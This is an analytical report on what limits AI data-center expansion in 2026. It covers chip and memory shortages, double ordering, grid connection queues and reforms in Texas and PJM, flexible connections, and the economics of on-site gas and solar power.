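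The supply of advanced logic chips has tightened since 2025. Nvidia's Rubin chips compete with phone chips for 3-nanometer production capacity. AI agents have also revived demand for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators, and CPUs use the same advanced wafers. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21%. TSMC's smartphone revenue still rose 10% from the previous quarter, so AI buyers have not simply displaced phone makers.

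TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, although Wei attributed part of the increase to higher tool prices. TSMC doesn't usually add capacity to a generation that has reached its target, but it is building several more 3-nanometer factories. *台积电法说会* (张), which includes a Chinese transcript of the October call, gives start dates of the first half of 2027 for a factory in Taiwan, the third quarter of 2027 for one in Arizona, and 2028 for one in Japan and another in Taiwan. TSMC also expects to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027. Even so, Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

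The signs of scarcity are clearest in memory. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, as Sean reports. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes in a single accelerator would go from about $3,800 to $8,500. Part of the rise comes from a shift to the more expensive HBM4, which should make up 51% of shipments in 2027. In *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, Han (2026) reported in July that long-term agreements were locking up a growing share of the world's DRAM capacity. Buyers without such agreements have to compete for the rest.

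The shortage extends to ordinary DRAM, which competes with HBM for wafers. The value of South Korea's DRAM exports in October 2026 was 360.5% higher than a year earlier, according to 中财网's *HBM爆发驱动存储涨价 DRAM紧缺延续至2027年* (2026). But TrendForce expects DRAM price increases to slow from 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 to 0–5% in each of the last two quarters of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, is already in surplus. TrendForce expects flash contract prices to be flat or slightly down in early 2027 and to fall from the second quarter, while DRAM supply stays tight throughout 2027, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

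For AI companies, ordinary DRAM is mostly a problem of cost, since they can outbid the makers of phones and PCs. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash would take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rose by 50%. If total spending in 2026 is set at 100, spending on memory would rise from 47 to 102, and spending on everything else would fall from 53 to 48. The companies would then buy fewer buildings, processors and cooling systems, unless those became cheaper.

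That forecast is probably too high. By November TrendForce had lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts for both DRAM and flash. The August figures are also hard to reconcile with Bernstein's estimate that memory and storage make up about a quarter of the cost of a new AI data center, even allowing for the memory cloud companies buy for ordinary servers. But the direction of the forecast still matters, because expensive memory can hold back construction by using up budgets, even when there is no physical shortage.

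### Double ordering

Order books are an unreliable measure of a shortage because buyers have a reason to exaggerate. In *double ordering*, a buyer that expects to receive only part of its order asks for more than it needs, or places the same order with several suppliers and plans to cancel the extras.

Suppose three companies each need 100 accelerators and the manufacturer can make 240, which it divides in proportion to orders. Each company receives 80% of its order, or 80 accelerators. Next time, each orders 125, expecting to receive 100. Because all three do this, each still gets 80, and they raise their orders again.

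| Round | Total orders | Share of orders filled | Each buyer receives | Apparent shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 80% | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 375 | 64% | 80 | 135 |
| 3 | 469 | 51% | 80 | 229 |

The real shortage is 60 throughout. If the manufacturer built enough capacity to fill the third round of orders, it would have 169 accelerators that nobody needed. The exaggeration also tends to disappear suddenly, because buyers cut their orders as soon as they expect full delivery.

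Total chip orders can exceed real demand even when no buyer deliberately over-orders. If two AI laboratories each expect to win the same customers, both will order the chips to serve them, and one will have ordered too many.

### The case that chips bind

The argument that chips are the binding constraint on AI data centers has five premises. The first four concern how many accelerators factories can make, and the fifth links that number to the amount of compute in operation.

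1. AI designers already take nearly all the HBM and advanced packaging, so making more accelerators requires more capacity.

Designers can, however, use less of a scarce part. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that some are considering stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve. The dies in two of the taller stacks would make three of the shorter ones, enough for 50% more accelerators, each with a third less memory. The shorter stacks would cost 10–20% more per unit of capacity, because each still needs a base die. Making 50% more accelerators would also require 50% more packaging, which Wei says is already limiting his customers. The change could therefore ease the memory shortage but soon be limited by the shortage of packaging.

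2. Suppliers cannot close the gap soon.

Packaging is a counterexample. Use of packaging capacity fell from almost full in early 2025 to about 85% within a single quarter, and TrendForce's projections suggest that supply could loosen again. The premise is stronger for HBM and advanced logic. TrendForce expects HBM to be short through 2027, and several of TSMC's new factories will not open until 2028. DRAM price increases have slowed, but prices at several times their former level still indicate scarcity.

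3. Buyers would pay far more for additional parts than they cost to make.

Wei told analysts that he envied the 86% gross margin of a memory company, compared with 67.7% at TSMC. Epoch AI notes that major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines inside them, as one would expect if supply were a binding constraint. Market power alone cannot explain the rise in memory prices, because the same three companies controlled HBM before prices soared. Prices are a poorer guide to shortages at TSMC. Wei says the company avoids sudden large increases that could drive customers out of business, so customers wait for an allocation instead.

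4. Unfilled orders represent real demand.

Double ordering is the main reason to doubt this, and TSMC evidently takes it seriously. Wei said he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC makes its own, lower estimate of demand and still sees a large gap. Its willingness to spend over $60 billion in a year is some evidence that it believes that estimate, since it would be left with empty factories if demand fell short. Memory contracts may also discourage inflated orders if they commit the buyer to pay, but they can let a nervous buyer reserve more than it needs. Over-ordering probably makes a real shortage look larger than it is.

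5. If the factories made more accelerators, the accelerators would soon be running.

This is the weakest premise, and it contradicts Morgan Stanley's view that there are now more chips than places to put them. Strong chip sales cannot settle the matter because, as Sean (2026) points out in *TSMC's record October*, chipmakers get paid when they ship, but data centers earn nothing until they have power. TSMC's revenue that month was a record, 59.7% higher than a year earlier, but it would have been the same if none of the chips had been installed.

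TSMC's Wei said in July that the company was checking the progress of data centers, down to the racks, to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies in the United States. It described the results as good but has not published what the teams found. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) mentions the inspections alongside a June report that only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026 had begun construction.

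Nvidia's accounts provide a partial check on whether there is a surplus of accelerators. In January 2026 it held finished goods that had cost $8.8 billion to make, including about $2.45 billion of H200s that it probably meant to sell in China. The rest came to less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of the value of the components used in Nvidia's accelerators in the last quarter of 2025, which looks more like normal working stock than a glut. But a surplus caused by late buildings or missing power would consist of accelerators that cloud companies have bought and cannot yet plug in, and those are no longer in Nvidia's inventory.

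## Grid connections

A power shortage is the most common explanation for accelerators that have nowhere to run, but the term is used for three different problems. A region may generate too little energy over a year. It may generate enough over the year but have too few power plants to meet peak demand. Or it may have enough plants but no line or substation that can supply a large new load at a particular site.

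### Energy, peak capacity and connection

Existing American power plants could supply more data centers by running more often, so a lack of energy over the year is not what delays new ones. Data centers used just over 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, or 4.8% of US electricity, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). Another gigawatt of data centers, running at 70% of its maximum, would add about 0.15 percentage points to that share. Coal plants ran at 42% of their capacity in 2023, down from 61% in 2014, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. At the 2014 rate, the 188 GW of coal plants still open at the end of 2024 would generate about 310 TWh more a year, which is more than all the country's data centers use. Running them that much would cause more pollution and more wear on old plants.

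Capacity is scarcer at peak hours. Grid operators must meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so they credit each plant with what it will probably produce then. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia, has credited coal plants with 84% of their rated capacity, gas plants with 78%, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. At those percentages, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar.

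PJM appears to have little spare generating capacity, judging by its auction prices. It pays plants, through auctions, to be available at peak hours, and the bill rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). The July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 megawatts of new resources for 2028–29, although PJM had raised its demand forecast for that year by roughly 2,000 megawatts, mostly because of data centers.

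The longest delays come from connecting to the grid. A data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the work on the grid takes 5 to 10 years, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). The paper puts the time from planning to connection at ten years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, seven in Virginia, five in Atlanta and two and a half in Dallas. Developers in the three American markets buy the same chips and borrow from the same lenders, so local conditions must explain most of the difference between those markets.

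Limits on peak generating capacity and on grid connections are hard to separate completely, because a utility may refuse to connect a customer whose demand the region's plants could not meet on a hot afternoon. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that data-center demand in 2030 will equal 20–30% of generating capacity in Virginia and under 10% in Texas. This is consistent with the shorter wait in Dallas, but it is weak evidence because the projection covers six large technology companies and leaves out the newcomers that plan much of the new capacity.

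### How a large load gets connected

The developer applies to the local utility, saying how much power it wants, where and by when. Engineers at the utility or the grid operator then model the grid at its annual peak with the new customer added. The central calculation is simple:

room for new load = what the lines and substations can carry − what other customers have reserved

If a line can carry 1,000 megawatts and other customers have reserved 800, it has room for 200. A 500-megawatt data center would need upgrades that add 300 megawatts, even if the other customers use their full 800 for only a few hours a year.

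Engineers also study how the site would behave during a grid disturbance. Data centers protect their servers by switching to backup power when the grid's voltage dips. If many do this at once, demand falls so suddenly that it can destabilize the grid. In June 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, reported that four groups of large customers could together drop more than 3.2 GW of demand in one disturbance, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. ERCOT now wants each applicant to provide a *dynamic model*, a simulation of how its equipment responds to such events.

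If the study finds that the grid needs upgrades such as new lines, utilities have generally recovered the cost from all their customers, at rates that regulators approve. This worries regulators when the new customer is a data center that may never open. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the cost of the December 2025 capacity auction to data centers that were not due to open until 2027 and 2028. Grid operators are therefore moving more of the cost to the applicant, as Texas already does and PJM is working to do. Since 2023, Britain has charged new customers on local networks for any reinforcement that costs more than £1,720 per kilovolt-ampere, a unit close to a kilowatt.

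Once the developer accepts the cost, it signs an agreement and the utility starts work. The utility may have to acquire land, get permits for a line and wait for transformers, whose lead times have roughly doubled since 2021. The connection must pass final tests before it is energized, and a failed test can delay it again.

### Two different queues

The most quoted figure for delays on the American grid is the median wait for power plants, which rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centers apply through a separate process for large loads, with its own rules and waiting times. The two queues are especially easy to confuse in Texas because they are almost the same size. In June 2026, requests to connect there totaled 463 GW for power plants and 474 GW for large customers, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state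 senators.

The queue for power plants still affects data centers, because a plant that can't connect adds nothing to peak capacity. Works in Progress reports that the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had been waiting at least five years.

Texas publishes the most detailed figures on large loads. Connection requests there rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and then doubled by June 2026. About 90% come from data centers. For comparison, record demand on the whole Texas grid is 85.5 GW, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).

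Very little of this is close to opening. ERCOT (2026) divided the requests it had in April into stages:

| Stage | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72% |
| Studies under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to receive power, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Most of the developers counted in the total had not yet given ERCOT enough information to begin a review, and many may have no tenant or loan either. The total therefore does not show that hundreds of gigawatts of data centers are waiting for electricity.

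The last two rows suggest that grid connections are not what holds back every project. About a third of the load approved to draw power was not drawing any. By June, ERCOT (2026) had approved 8.9 GW, but the sites' individual peaks that month added up to only 4.0 GW. Some of this gap is normal because campuses open hall by hall, and the figures also include cryptocurrency miners and factories. Even so, customers with several gigawatts of approved load still lacked something else, such as a finished building, servers or a tenant.

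Song and colleagues put Virginia's planned data-center capacity at 37.5 GW, compared with 11.3 GW in operation. This is the nearest mid-Atlantic equivalent to the Texas queue, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Virginia figure counts developers' plans rather than applications to a utility.

### Why speculative requests clog the queue

Until recently, a company could join the Texas queue by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. A developer that doesn't know where it will get power soonest has good reason to apply in several places, even if it plans to build in only one. Others apply before they have a customer, because a place in line makes their land more valuable. This resembles double ordering of chips, but each extra request also takes engineers' time. ERCOT designed its process for 40 to 50 projects and received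 225 requests in 2025.

Withdrawn applications disrupt grid connections more than the volume of paperwork does. Suppose three data centers of 400 megawatts each apply, one after another, to connect to a substation with room for 500. The first fits. The second needs a new line, and once engineers add that line to their model, there is enough room for the third to connect at little cost. If the second developer withdraws, nobody is paying for the line. The engineers have to study the third project again, and its developer may have to pay for the whole line and wait several more years.

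Power plants have had this problem for decades. Developers withdrew 72% of the connection requests they had made since 2000, according to Works in Progress. In one extreme case, a new study raised the upgrade costs of a 242-megawatt wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project was running. Longer and less predictable waits give developers more reason to file extra requests.

### New rules in 2026

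On June 18, 2026, the Texas utility commission approved a process called *Batch Zero*, in which ERCOT studies projects of 75 megawatts or more together instead of one at a time. When a project drops out, the results for the others change less than they would under individual studies. The group can also share the cost of a line that several projects need.

Applicants must also show that they are serious by providing a qualifying earlier study, a dynamic model and financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. ERCOT can ask a sample of applicants for purchase orders, land agreements and tenant contracts. The security for a one-gigawatt site is $50 million, about 0.1% of the cost of the finished data center. That could deter a developer with little more than an option on farmland, but it is a minor expense for a hyperscaler.

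Even with these filters, about 205 GW was eligible in late July, more than twice the state's record demand. Each project that gets through will receive a power allocation for each year from 2028 to 2032, and ERCOT expects to finish the transmission plan in the fall of 2027. Batch Zero should therefore make the wait more predictable, but it will do little to help developers who hope to open data centers in 2027.

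On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection, covering its ownership, water use, power needs and effects on the community. In response, ERCOT paused energizing large data centers and cryptocurrency facilities, among other steps, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit in December, as Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*. The first group, about 300 projects, will not move forward until mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

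BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and add up to $15 billion to project costs, as Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. The immediate loss must be much smaller, because large customers of every kind in Texas had only about 6 GW operating in April. The pause is still a useful test of what limits delivery. If finished halls full of servers have had no power since August, permission to connect was what limited those sites, though companies may have sent their chips to other states instead.

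In January 2026, PJM published a plan called "connect and manage," which would let large customers connect before the grid upgrades are complete. In exchange, they would risk having PJM cut their supply when the grid is under strain. Customers that bring their own generation could reduce that risk.

Other countries have gone further in choosing between customers. Britain and Germany now favor projects that are closest to ready over those that applied first. The Netherlands gives priority to housing, hospitals, schools and defense. According to Song and colleagues, grid operators in the Netherlands, Denmark and Canada have stopped accepting new applications.

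### Flexible connection

Under a *flexible connection*, a data center agrees to draw less from the grid at peak hours in return for being connected sooner. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts, and its other customers use 800 at the peak but more than 500 for only 22 hours a year. Under an ordinary connection, the line has room for only 200 megawatts more. A 500-megawatt data center could connect without a line upgrade if it dropped to 200 megawatts during those 22 hours, giving up at most 0.15% of the electricity it could use in a year. It could make up the shortfall with batteries or backup generators, or postpone some of its computing.

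Works in Progress and Song and colleagues cite an estimate that the US grid could accept 76 GW of new load on roughly these terms, or about 10% of national peak demand. Works in Progress gives the condition as disconnecting for 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. A site that reduced its draw instead of disconnecting could spread the same cut over more hours. The 76 GW is more than three times the total for all the sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database.

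The cost of batteries to cover interruptions looks modest. Works in Progress cites a price of $1,300 per kilowatt for four-hour batteries and expects each interruption to last a few hours at most. Enough batteries to replace a full gigawatt would cost $1.3 billion, or about 3% of the price of the data center. If an operator's racks were ready but sat idle, they would depreciate by that much in about three months.

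The full 76 GW may not materialize. It is a national total, and the substations where developers want to build may not have room. A flexible customer still needs a physical connection, and grid operators generally assess an application by its maximum draw at the annual peak, ignoring any offer to use less. Data centers may also choose not to be flexible. All the organized US grids offer power plants a faster connection without guaranteed access, but 87% of the capacity requested is for the slower, guaranteed kind. Plants that give up the guarantee usually lose the payments for being available at peak hours. Data centers don't receive these payments, but they may have promised their tenants uninterrupted service.

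Song and colleagues list Texas, Alberta, Ireland, France, Britain and the Netherlands as places that already allow agreements to cut demand or connections without guaranteed supply. These rules alone don't show that any AI data center has opened sooner because of them. The closest case is xAI's first site in Memphis, which could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024 and installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines to run until grid upgrades were complete. But xAI at first took very little electricity from the grid, whereas a flexible customer would take nearly all its electricity from it. How many developers would accept a flexible connection is still largely untested.

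### Whether electricity is the binding constraint

CSIS argued in a 2025 report that electricity was the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. OpenAI, which would benefit from getting power faster, funded the report. Works in Progress agrees that developers can't get enough power, but argues that the country has the electricity and is failing to connect it.

CSIS cites an estimate that more than 80 GW of US data centers could open by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year. These figures don't quite match, since 80 GW running at full power all year would use only about 700 TWh. The 80 GW may exclude cooling, or the energy estimate may be too high. But even half as much new demand would be a shock, because US electricity use had barely grown since 2007.

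CSIS then argues that reliable generating capacity has not kept pace. The rated capacity of US power plants rose by 172 GW between 2010 and the time of the report, to 1,318 GW, but much of the increase was wind and solar, which replaced coal. When CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country, it found that capacity at peak hours had stagnated and may have fallen. CSIS acknowledges that this adjustment is rough. PJM's ratings reflect its own weather and mix of plants and could be quite wrong for Texas or Arizona.

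CSIS concludes from this that the country has almost no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers requires another gigawatt of reliable generation in the same region. That conclusion holds only for data centers that insist on full power at every hour of the year, because much of the grid is idle outside the peak. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half the time. If enough developers accept flexible connections, which require them to draw less grid power at the peak, CSIS's conclusion no longer holds.

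CSIS also argues that new plants will arrive too slowly. It expected a gas plant whose owner ordered turbines in 2025 to open in 2030 or later, and Crosier and colleagues now put the lead time for turbines at five to seven years. Works in Progress agrees that new supply is slow but attributes the delay to the connection queue, where thousands of megawatts of solar and batteries are waiting. Evidence from Texas supports this explanation. The state added about 23 GW between 2024 and 2025, and it lets power plants connect before grid upgrades are finished if they accept occasional limits on their output. Clearing the queue would help less in PJM, where 10 GW of solar counts as only 1.3 GW at peak demand, although even a small addition can lower prices sharply when supply in an auction is tight.

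CSIS argues that developers care more about getting power quickly than about anything else, including chips. It cites waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia and xAI's costly rented generators, both good evidence that connections were scarce in those places. CSIS also states that hyperscalers could not power all the chips they already had. That would be the most direct evidence, but CSIS does not say how many chips sat idle. Its judgment that chips were a secondary concern also dates from 2025, and memory and advanced logic are in much shorter supply now, so it does not settle whether chips are still secondary.

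The two diagnoses probably fit different regions. PJM is short of capacity at peak hours, and connecting data centers faster without requiring flexibility would make it run short sooner. Texas has been adding power plants quickly, and data centers there have mostly been waiting for studies, new lines and, since August, the state's permission. That advantage may not last, because ERCOT forecasts that it will run short of power in the summer of 2028.

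## On-site power and the cost of waiting

A developer facing a five-year wait for a grid connection can build a power plant at the site instead. The industry often calls this *behind-the-meter* power because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility's meter. It usually costs more than grid power, but developers can afford the difference because they spend so much more on chips than on electricity. On-site power is the main counterargument to the view, held by CSIS and others, that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing.

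### The argument that builders can buy their way out

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky makes a similar case in a later Epoch guide, starting from the premise that companies willing to pay for AI chips can probably also pay for power. Bernstein's cost figures support this, and so does an example in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024). In that example, 20,480 Nvidia H100 GPUs use $20.7 million of electricity a year, or about 12 cents per GPU per hour.

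The next premise is that American power supply stopped growing because demand did. Ostrovsky notes that inflation-adjusted electricity prices have been roughly flat since the early 2000s, which suggests that utilities had no trouble meeting demand. On this view, supply should rise if demand does. That is plausible over a decade, but two decades of flat demand are weak evidence of how quickly the industry can respond to a sudden jump.

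Ostrovsky names three sources of extra power: gas turbines, solar panels with batteries, and the spare grid capacity that flexible data centers could use. But batteries currently run down after a few hours, and Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be flexible if that were easy.

Another premise is that companies don't need all their power in one place. Training a leading model could require 10 GW by 2030, more than the largest US power plant's capacity of about 7 GW, but fiber-optic cables could connect several data centers so that they share one training run.

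Ostrovsky concludes that the United States will "probably" produce enough power. That could be right for 2030 even if power limits how much data-center capacity opens in 2027. In the shorter term, the argument depends on how much builders lose by waiting and whether anyone can sell them a power plant sooner.

### Putting a price on delay

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much more a builder should pay for faster power. It compares four options at 4,317 locations across the continental United States: a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two off-grid systems of solar panels and batteries. One of the solar-and-battery systems distributes alternating current (AC), like the grid, and the other direct current (DC).

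Solar panels, batteries and chips all work on DC, so a DC system needs less equipment and loses less energy in conversion. Its power costs 18% less than the AC version's on average, a saving of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. In West Texas, the DC system supplies power at 27 cents, compared with 33 cents for the AC system.

The off-grid systems must meet the data center's full demand in 99% of the hours in a year, so the cost of solar depends mainly on the longest cloudy spell, which the batteries have to cover. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents in Colorado and 61 cents in California.

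On energy cost alone, the grid usually wins. Newkirk and colleagues then add the value of the computing that the owner loses before the power arrives:

value of lost compute = number of GPUs × idle hours × rental price per GPU-hour

speed-adjusted cost of energy = (construction cost + running cost + value of lost compute) ÷ energy delivered

They discount all these amounts, including the energy, at 7% a year over the life of the system. They value a GPU-hour at $2.40, a market rental price for H100s, reasoning that a company whose own use of a chip is worth less than that should rent it out. In the 2024 example, an hour of computing at that price is worth about 20 times as much as the electricity it uses.

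| Option | Years until power | Share of locations where it is cheapest | Share if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 2 | 85% | 55% |
| AC solar and batteries | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Off-grid gas | 4 | About 0% | 35% |
| Grid | 2.5–5 | 15% | 9% |

Grid power is still the better option where electricity is cheap and the wait for a connection is fairly short. In East Texas and Georgia, for instance, industrial customers pay less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and the assumed wait is three years.

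The 85% is a share of the map, so solar may not suit 85% of planned data centers. The grid waits are uncertain because Newkirk and colleagues had to take them from the queue for power plants. The researchers leave out the cost of grid upgrades, which favors the grid, but they also assume that developers can easily get hundreds or thousands of acres for solar panels. Some of the safety equipment for large direct-current systems is not yet on the market.

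### The cost of a year's delay

One of the sites in the study has 100,000 GPUs and a design load of 131 megawatts. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a year's delay forgoes this much gross revenue:

100,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2 = $1.75 billion

If the site runs at its full design load all year, paying 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour costs:

131,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.05 = $57 million

Twelve days of delay would therefore cost as much as a year of more expensive electricity. The delay happens only once and the higher price may last for many years, but even 20 years at $57 million a year comes to less than $1.75 billion.

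This calculation overstates the loss for a builder that has not yet bought its chips, because a delay also postpones their cost. If the servers cost $36,000 per GPU, or $3.6 billion in total, and last six years, buying them a year later avoids $600 million of depreciation and, at 8% interest, about $290 million in financing costs. That reduces the loss to roughly $860 million, and the builder also saves on electricity and staff.

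The full $1.75 billion is closer to the cost of an unexpected delay, when the racks have already arrived and the owner can't use them elsewhere. A developer that knows from the start that a grid connection will take five years can order its chips later.

Newkirk and colleagues count the full rental value for every year before the site opens, as if the GPUs were ready on the first day. But developers choose a power source years before they buy chips, and correcting for this could reverse the study's main result. At the median location, DC solar and the grid are equally attractive when a GPU-hour is worth $1.61. In the example above, buying the chips later saves about $1.01 per GPU-hour. Subtracting that from the study's $2.40 leaves $1.39, which is below $1.61, so the grid would be more attractive than solar at more than half the locations.

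Solar would still make sense for companies that earn far more than the market rent from their chips. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, estimates that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, the H100s in the study would bring in about $16 billion a year per gigawatt, although newer chips do more work with the same power. The report says that at $100 billion a year, a $5 billion power plant for a one-gigawatt site can pay for itself in 20 days, but the same revenue also has to pay for the data center and for developing the models.

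The correction does less to weaken the case for temporary gas power, which the study did not model. Many developers plan to run their own generators until the grid connection arrives, then keep them as backup or move them. At $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a plant for the 100,000-GPU site would cost a little over $500 million. Opening a year sooner would be worth more than that, even if the developer then abandoned the plant.

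### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Being willing to pay helps only if the equipment is available. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wait for a gas turbine has grown from about 18 months to three or four years. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years, depending on the turbine model. Their gas scenarios assume a three-year wait, the shortest any manufacturer had reported, so gas may be even slower than their main results suggest.

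Manufacturers' order books are consistent with these long waits. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had nearly 70 GW on order, 15 GW of it booked in one quarter (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

Some of this demand is speculative. Holbrook and colleagues describe buyers who put down deposits on turbines without a data center to use them. Some have profited, because a place in the production line can be worth more than its original price. In one sale, the new buyer paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% with all costs included, for delivery within a couple of years instead of about five.

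AI companies can afford such premiums. If an entire power plant cost 46% more, the extra $2.3 billion per gigawatt would be about 5% of the price of the data center. But buying another company's place in line for a turbine does not increase the supply. Data centers compete with utilities for the same turbines, so one that goes to a private site may delay a plant that would have supplied the grid.

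More gas turbines are on the way, as the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia returns to the US market and the three main turbine makers expand, according to Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026).

Developers have also found substitutes, such as reciprocating engines, which use pistons like a truck engine and come in units of about 0.5 to 20 megawatts. Utilities buy relatively few of them. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers of on-site power equipment with data-center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. The engine maker INNIO plans to expand its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW in 2030, and Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level.

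Powering a large campus with small generators takes many of them. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has over 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Together they can generate more than 2.1 GW for 1.4 GW of IT power, and the extra capacity can run cooling and cover for engines that are out of service.

Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, are another alternative. Bloom Energy has nearly all the orders, with 3.8 GW by SemiAnalysis's count. Fuel cells avoid the wait for turbines and much of the air pollution, but nobody has yet run them at the scale of several gigawatts.

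### Gas supply and air permits

The United States has plenty of natural gas, but an on-site plant needs a pipeline that can deliver enough of it every day. Developers should have a *firm* contract, because a pipeline company can cut off customers with interruptible service when capacity is tight. The Nexus Hubbard campus has a contract for enough gas to run about 750 megawatts of engines, while its pending air permit covers 5,230 megawatts. The developer may plan to sign more contracts, but for now most of the proposed plant has no announced fuel supply.

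Pipelines are relatively easy to build in Texas, where a line within the state mainly needs approval from the Texas Railroad Commission. One developer in Sweetwater has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, a small fraction of the cost of a large data center. But the builder of a private line can't take land, so one unwilling owner can force a new route. Lines that need federal approval can take longer, and the pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico missed its planned opening date.

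Air permits depend on how much a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. Under federal rules, a simple gas turbine plant generally faces a major review if it could emit 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. With good emission controls, a plant might release 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour:

250,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.10 grams = 241 US tons

At that rate, a plant reaches the limit at about 259 megawatts, far less than a gigawatt campus needs. In Dallas and Houston, where ozone already exceeds federal standards, the limit is 25 tons, or about 26 megawatts. A developer can avoid the major review by accepting a cap on hours or fuel, but then can't run the plant at full power all year.

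Holbrook and colleagues say an air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Permitting can be much quicker for fuel cells. Texas approved a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant in under four weeks, for a fee of $900. That permit is poor evidence that the plant will open, because the applicant didn't have to show it had a tenant, financing or gas.

### Doing without the grid

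On-site plants also have to match the reliability of the grid, which is available about 99.93% of the time on average, with roughly six hours of outages a year. This requires spare generators, because an off-grid site has no other source of power when one fails.

AI companies have made on-site power easier by accepting more interruptions. Meta designs many of its own AI data centers for 99% availability, or about 88 hours of downtime a year, and leaves out backup generators, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Newkirk and colleagues find that 99% is usually a sensible target. Raising availability from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in extra computing, but going to 99.9% costs more than the extra computing is worth at every location they tested.

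The grid's stability is harder to replace. During training, thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, so the site's demand can change within milliseconds. A large grid absorbs much of this change through the momentum of its spinning generators, while an off-grid site needs batteries or other equipment for this. Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, says its data-center clients install batteries with about half the power capacity of their gas plants.

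Off-grid solar also makes short circuits harder to detect. Breakers often detect a short circuit by the surge of current that follows. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current, but the electronics attached to solar panels and batteries allow only about 1.2 to 2 times, so a breaker may fail to trip unless the site has extra equipment.

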